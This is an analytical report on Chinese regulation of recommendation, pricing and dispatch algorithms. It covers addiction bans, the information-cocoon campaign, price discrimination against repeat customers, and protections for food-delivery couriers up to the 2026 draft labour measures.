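Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, asked students at Chinese universities to turn off recommendations in their short-video apps, then measured their willingness to wait for a larger reward. Men became more patient and women did not change, which the researchers attributed to men's taste for more stimulating videos. Together, the studies suggest that turning off recommendations could benefit some users, though nobody has shown this for people who found the setting on their own.

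### A ban on addiction without a definition

Under Article 8, providers may not set up algorithmic models that lead any user into addiction or excessive spending, and they must regularly review their algorithms, data and results. Creemers linked the clause on spending to a fear of household debt, since Alibaba and Tencent lend money as well as selling things.

Article 18 also requires providers to develop versions of their services suited to minors and to make beneficial content easy for them to reach. Providers may not push anything that could lead minors to copy dangerous acts, violate social morals or pick up bad habits, and may not use recommendations to get minors addicted to the internet.

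Neither article defines addiction. The Chinese word in both, *chenmi*, can mean being engrossed as well as being addicted, so it does not set a medical test. Toner asked how the ban could be compatible with Douyin, which serves video after video to keep people watching. An algorithm that has learned what someone enjoys will also make the app harder to put down, and the Provisions do not say when that becomes unlawful. Samuel Adams, in *China's draft algorithm regulations*, asked how a court would recognise addiction and what a plaintiff would have to prove about its cause. Xiong saw a difficulty for inspectors too, because anyone can find an unlawful post, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm show up only in statistics on many users over a long time.

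Eamon Barrett predicted in *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first* (2021) that the CAC would leave the terms undefined, because vague wording lets officials act as they like and makes companies cautious. The final text did leave them undefined.

For minors, officials have begun to replace the general ban with specific prohibitions, which inspectors can check without deciding what counts as addiction. On 18 September 2026 the CAC published a 25-article draft regulation, open for comment until 17 October. According to China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026), the draft would bar platforms from letting under-16s host livestreams and let them watch livestreams only in a "minor mode". It would also ban virtual companions and virtual relatives for minors, partly because experts fear that children will become attached to them.

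Article 19 requires providers to take account of older people's needs in travel, medical care, shopping and everyday errands, and to detect and deal with online fraud.

### The campaign against information cocoons

In November 2024, the CAC and the three co-signing agencies launched a campaign against what they called typical problems with recommendation algorithms. Its targets included repetitive content that creates "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, unfair prices and the treatment of couriers, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* reports that companies had until the end of December to inspect and correct themselves. Officials checked the results in January and were to finish a deeper assessment by 14 February 2025.

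According to Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao, the notice came with a checklist under which each company was to examine, for information cocoons and addiction, how users choose their interests, how it manages user tags, whether its measures against addiction work and how it protects personal information. These are largely the duties in Articles 8, 10 and 17, which had taken effect nearly three years earlier.

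The platforms responded with new controls. By May 2025 Douyin had a tool that showed users their recent browsing and let them adjust their preferences, according to Yicai's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*. The lifestyle app Xiaohongshu built a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. Douyin's tool partly addresses Toner's objection, because it works from what people have watched and not just from tags. Neither company's announcement shows that feeds became more varied. It is also unclear how much harm the cocoons do, because in the 2022 Douyin experiment four weeks without personalisation did not change how polarised people's opinions were.

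The campaign also aimed to make companies promote "healthy content", as Li (2024) reports in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms*. In *What We Can Learn From China's Proposed AI Regulations*, Spandana Singh (2021) of the Open Technology Institute, an American policy group, welcomed the draft Provisions' notices, audits and opt-outs, many of which her own organisation had promoted. But she called the duty to follow "mainstream values" extremely problematic, because the government could use it to decide what recommendation systems may prioritise and so reshape online culture. Her verdict also applies to the final text, although its user rights are somewhat weaker than those she praised. Douyin users can turn off personalised recommendations, but not the material that Article 11 requires the company to promote.

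Both aims reappear in the Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025), an industry standard in effect since 24 December 2025. A state-backed research academy drafted it with Kuaishou, Alibaba, Meituan, Didi and the travel company Tongcheng. ByteDance is not on the list. The standard is voluntary, and it separates what companies "shall" do from what they merely "should":

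- They shall provide a convenient switch for personalised recommendations, and a "not interested" option on individual items.
- They shall let users choose interest tags if they recommend by such tags.
- They should let users turn each type of content up or down.
- They shall offer a mode for minors, with limits on features such as time online, and should offer one for older people, with larger text and voice control.
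- They shall tell users the real reason why they cannot claim a coupon or subsidy, unless it is a trade secret.

The standard's rules on addiction are closer to something a company could test than those in the Provisions. Companies must not use highly repetitive content to get users hooked, and should break up runs of similar items. The standard also suggests measuring how widely recommendations range across the available content, but sets no minimum. Its rules on notice are lenient, because they count an app's settings page as a prominent place to explain an algorithm.

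The standard also recommends anti-addiction reminders at night, but these can backfire. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on an unnamed major short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep, and showed them to a random group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm, which learned from the clips of a taste for celebrity videos it had missed and then recommended more of them. A reminder outside the feed, such as a pop-up, might avoid this because the algorithm would have no video to learn from.

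## Price discrimination and the protection of gig workers

The campaign that led Douyin to add new feed controls also covered unfair prices and the treatment of couriers. Article 21 of the Provisions covers prices, and Article 20 covers couriers, drivers and other workers who get their jobs from an app. Each article is a single sentence that leaves its penalties to other laws. For prices, the PIPL is a suitable law because it contains a similar ban, as Creemers noted, and much larger fines. Many couriers have no such legal backing because Chinese labour law mainly protects people who count as employees.

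### Charging regular customers more

Article 21 forbids providers from using algorithms to give consumers unreasonably different prices or terms because of their preferences, trading habits or similar characteristics. The best-known form is "big data kill-the-familiar", which *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (Cheng, 2026) describes as charging frequent or repeat users more than new customers.

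Paul Triolo, then a senior fellow at the Paulson Institute, explained the method in DigiChina's collection of comments on the draft. A platform builds a pricing model from personal data, without customers' knowledge or consent, and uses it to estimate the highest price each person will accept. People who have bought the same thing before, own expensive phones or make purchases that suggest a large budget may pay more. A platform can charge regular customers more because those who have stopped comparing prices are unlikely to leave over a small increase. Triolo saw the ban as part of a wider backlash against the large platforms, which had grown for years with little regulation and competed by predatory means.

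Suppose Lin and Zhao look up the same hotel room for the same night on the same travel app. Lin sees a price of 400 yuan and Zhao sees 460. The reason for the difference determines whether it is lawful.

| Why Zhao pays 60 yuan more | Likely result under Article 21 |
|---|---|
| Lin has a coupon for her first booking | Allowed, if every new customer can get one |
| Zhao searched two hours later, after most rooms had sold | Allowed, because anyone searching then would see 460 yuan |
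| Zhao often books expensive rooms and rarely compares prices | Banned |
| The app lists 460 yuan for everyone but sends Lin a private coupon, because it predicts that she will otherwise leave | Unclear |

Article 21 gives no examples, so these results are inferences from its wording. Antitrust guidelines from February 2021 lend some support to the new-customer coupon, since they accept first-purchase offers, for a reasonable period, as a justification when a dominant platform treats customers differently. The private coupon is harder to judge because the app lowered only Lin's price, but both customers pay exactly what they would have paid if it had added a surcharge for Zhao.

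Zhao would also struggle to prove his case. He sees only his own screen, and if he compares it with Lin's, the platform can attribute the difference to timing, stock or a promotion. In a well-known case from July 2021, before the Provisions, a district court in Shaoxing ruled for a woman who had paid 2,889 yuan through the travel app Ctrip for a hotel room that the hotel itself listed at 1,377.63 yuan. She belonged to Ctrip's "diamond" tier, which promised her discounts. The court awarded her about 4,777 yuan, most of it punitive damages of three times the price difference. But it relied on Ctrip's failure to show her the true price and keep its promise, so she did not have to prove that an algorithm had singled her out. Good public figures on how often platforms discriminate on price are hard to find.

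Pricing rules from late 2025 leave less room for argument. According to Xin, in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*, they ban personalised prices based on customers' willingness or ability to pay if the customers don't know about them. Lin's private coupon would probably break that ban unless the app disclosed how it chose who got one.

On 7 January 2026 SAMR and the CAC followed with measures on the rules platforms set for merchants and customers. The measures bar platforms from using data, algorithms or their own rules to charge different prices for the same goods or services under similar conditions. This wording avoids the question of what is "unreasonable", but a platform can still argue that new and regular customers are not in similar conditions. Liu Jian, a senior SAMR antitrust official quoted by Cheng, had admitted that clear boundaries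 were hard to draw because platforms' business models differ and involve many competing interests. The measures may help more with proof, since regulators can summon a platform's executives and make them explain a practice, as Xin reports, whereas customers comparing screenshots have no such power.

### Couriers and the "strictest algorithm"

Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' rights to pay and rest. Platforms must also "establish and perfect" (in DigiChina's translation) the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay, working time and rewards. The article sets no minimum pay rate or maximum shift length.

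"Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", the exposé that prompted the article, appeared in September 2020 in *Renwu* ("People"), a magazine belonging to a state-owned publishing house. It drew on years of research by Chinese labour sociologists. About six million people were delivering food by then, according to Sheehan, and Meituan and Ele.me held 98 per cent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set deadlines and calculated the pay for each trip. Because the two companies were competing fiercely, they often tuned these algorithms to cut delivery times and pay as far as they could. Couriers ran red lights and rode against the traffic to keep up. One described seeing another courier die under a bus at a junction, and riding on because his own order was late.

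The story spread quickly and caused public outrage. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time. Many commentators dismissed these changes as cosmetic because they passed the problem on to customers. A leading television anchor demanded that the platforms treat couriers as people, not machines.

In July 2021 SAMR, the CAC and five other agencies issued guidance on food couriers. Its first provision told platforms to set delivery times and workloads with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the "strictest algorithm". Suppose ten couriers make the same trip. Nine take 30 to 34 minutes, and one, who runs red lights, takes 22. If the platform bases its deadline on the fastest trip, the other nine must take the same risks or be late. A moderate algorithm would set the deadline closer to the typical time. The guidance also called for a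 minimum income for couriers and for more of them to be insured.

The worker clause appeared a month later as Article 17 of the draft Provisions. Sheehan at one point lists it among the additions to the final text, but he dates it to the August draft in his chronology, and Creemers discussed it on the day the draft came out.

### What changed for couriers

The platforms did respond. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan and Ele.me both stressed in their public algorithm registry entries that they had relaxed their deadlines. Meituan stated that its algorithm calculates four estimates of delivery time and uses the longest.

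If the four estimates for a trip were 28, 31, 33 and 36 minutes, the courier would get 36. That is more generous than using the shortest or the average, but whether it is enough depends on how Meituan makes the estimates. If all four rely on the past speeds of couriers who were rushing, even the longest may be too short for someone who stops at every red light. The public entry does not include enough detail to tell.

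There is little evidence of what happened to couriers afterwards. Sheehan did not try to measure it, though he cites anecdotal evidence that the work remained gruelling and precarious. Little public data is available to properly compare pay, hours and accidents before and after March 2022. The workforce had grown to more than 10 million food couriers by May 2026, according to a Xinhua feature on couriers' social insurance.

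Insurance is the easiest improvement to document. The same feature reports that over 27 million platform workers, including drivers as well as couriers, had joined a trial insurance scheme for injuries at work in 17 provinces. Liu Man (2026) reports in *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the scheme has since spread to every province, though disputes over who pays continue. In one Shanghai case, a courier died suddenly at home on the night after his last delivery, and a commercial insurer refused to pay because he had not died at work. Prosecutors objected that his death could not be separated so mechanically from the long run of orders before it. The expansion of injury cover owes more to labour policy than to Article 20, which does not mention insurance.

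Fines remain a common grievance. *Caijing*'s *84 Million Workers Trapped in Algorithms* (2026) describes a courier in Henan province who reached a shop and found it open to walk-in customers but not taking delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal, saying his evidence did not show the merchant's details. Other couriers told the magazine that appeals rarely succeeded, even after a traffic accident.

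Couriers have also had little freedom to press for better terms. Sheehan notes that strikes had been increasing in the years before the *Renwu* story, and that police often detained their leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me courier set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan considers it standard for the state to arrest people who organise without permission while passing rules to deal with the cause of the anger. Because organising other couriers to demand compliance is risky, a courier whose platform ignores Article 20 must rely on officials to notice.

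### The 2026 negative list

In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that platforms should avoid. The list covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing, so it combines the subjects of Articles 20 and 21. According to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026), the CAC called in the platforms on 3 February to press them to apply the list. MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports that nineteen major platforms sent representatives. Local regulators then ordered companies to inspect and correct themselves.

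The CAC published its first results on 8 May. Fourteen platforms had introduced 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode. Meituan introduced 13 of the measures, including changes to its rules on late deliveries and order assignment. The travel site Qunar set up a task force on price transparency and on discrimination against repeat customers.

Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) sets out what the companies promised:

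- Several major platforms would not assign orders differently because of a worker's sex, age or record of accepting orders.
- Platforms had made delivery windows more flexible and largely ended fines for lateness.
- Under identical conditions, they would not vary prices according to browsing history, willingness to pay, purchasing power, past spending or preferences.

The pricing commitment is much more specific than Article 21. It would rule out both the surcharge on Zhao and the private coupon for Lin, because the app based each on a prediction of what the customer would pay. The claim about fines is narrower than it sounds, because a platform could abolish every fine for lateness without helping the courier in Henan, who paid 50 yuan for cancelling an order.

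The CAC complained that some platforms had corrected problems selectively or refused to act until their competitors did. A delivery company that gives its couriers ten more minutes will look slower than its rival, and customers may switch. A rule that binds every platform removes this problem, but only if regulators enforce it evenly. The CAC promised special inspections when necessary and penalties for serious violations. Its figures count promises and measures but don't show how much couriers' deadlines or customers' prices changed.

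### The labour ministry's draft

Labour officials were working on the same problems. In February 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and six other departments issued guidance to 16 platform and logistics companies, according to Xinhua's *China issues labor guidance for platform firms to protect workers' rights* (2026). In April the central offices of the party and the State Council published guidelines for the whole sector. Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026) reports that these require platforms to align pay with the intensity of the work, consult workers' representatives and submit their algorithms for review. The aim is to broadly standardise labour practices by 2027.

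On 8 October the ministry published draft measures in 54 articles that would turn much of this guidance into binding rules. Seven departments wrote them jointly, according to China Daily's *Draft steps to better protect gig workers* (2026). The comment period closed on 8 November, and no final version had appeared by early December.

The draft would cover people whom a platform manages but does not fully employ, and Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026) notes that no departmental rule has brought them under labour law before. About 84 million people work in these new forms of employment, though some of them already count as employees. The draft would not cover people who use a platform to run their own business independently. Companies have exploited this kind of distinction. Liu describes a courier who had to say on camera that he wanted to become a self-employed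 business before he could register. A court later held that such a registration does not rule out an employment relationship, and Article 36 of the draft would forbid companies to push workers into registering this way.

The draft adds figures and procedures that Article 20 lacks. Zhang Xiaojie (2026) of Xinhua reports that pay for normal work could not fall below the local minimum wage after allowing for the cost of the worker's own equipment. Platforms would have to settle pay at least once a month, provide suitable rest after four hours of continuous work and stop misusing fines. If a worker disputed pay, hours, an assessment or an account ban, a person would have to reply within 48 hours.

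Two articles deal with algorithms directly. Article 28 makes the "moderate algorithm" of 2021 more concrete. Companies could not base general performance targets on clearly abnormal data or on data from rule-breaking. In the example of the ten couriers, the platform would have to discard the 22-minute trip. Companies would also have to explain to workers the basic principles, purposes and main workings of the algorithms that affect them, and the factors those algorithms use. Under Article 29, a person would have to check the facts before a company stopped sending someone orders, banned their account or demanded a large sum in compensation. The only exception is for major emergencies affecting public safety or the public interest.

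The courier in Henan would benefit from this, but he might not recover his 50 yuan. A fine that small would probably not count as a large sum, so the platform could still impose it automatically. He could then demand a human reply within 48 hours, but the human might reject his evidence just as the platform did. Scholars Liu interviewed want the final text to say when a worker may refuse an order without penalty and how to correct a wrong distance. They also want platforms to allow for closed roads and suspended ferries, and to deal fairly with delays that are not the worker's fault.

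The right to an explanation has limits too. In *An Enforceable List of Rights for New Workers*, Chen Bing (2026), a competition-law scholar at Nankai University, argues that full transparency is neither technically possible nor realistic in every setting. Chen wants regulators to distinguish between what companies must explain to workers in plain language, what they need only show officials, and what they may keep as trade secrets. For example, a courier might learn that distance and weather affect his deadline, but not how much each one counts.

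Guo Jinhui (2026) of Yicai reports that Huang Kun, a researcher at a Chinese labour institute, supports the draft's limiting oversight to algorithms that affect workers' basic rights, such as pay, privacy and appeals, because wider controls could hold back innovation. Huang also thinks the rules could help companies escape the destructive competition that leads them to squeeze workers.

If adopted, the measures would have the same legal rank as the Provisions, since both are departmental rules. But the draft includes a chapter on legal liability, which would fill a gap in enforcement. The CAC would lead the supervision of algorithms under the draft, as *Caijing* notes, so the agency that regulates news feeds would also examine how platforms treat their workers.

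Article 28 would let the government review whether an algorithm is reasonable. Chen suggests that officials compare samples of the work and pay that couriers receive, broken down by district, time of day, sex and length of service. Platforms could supply anonymised records and a simplified model instead of their core code. He also warns regulators to look at base pay, commissions, subsidies and fines together, because a platform could raise its rate per delivery and recover the money through fines.
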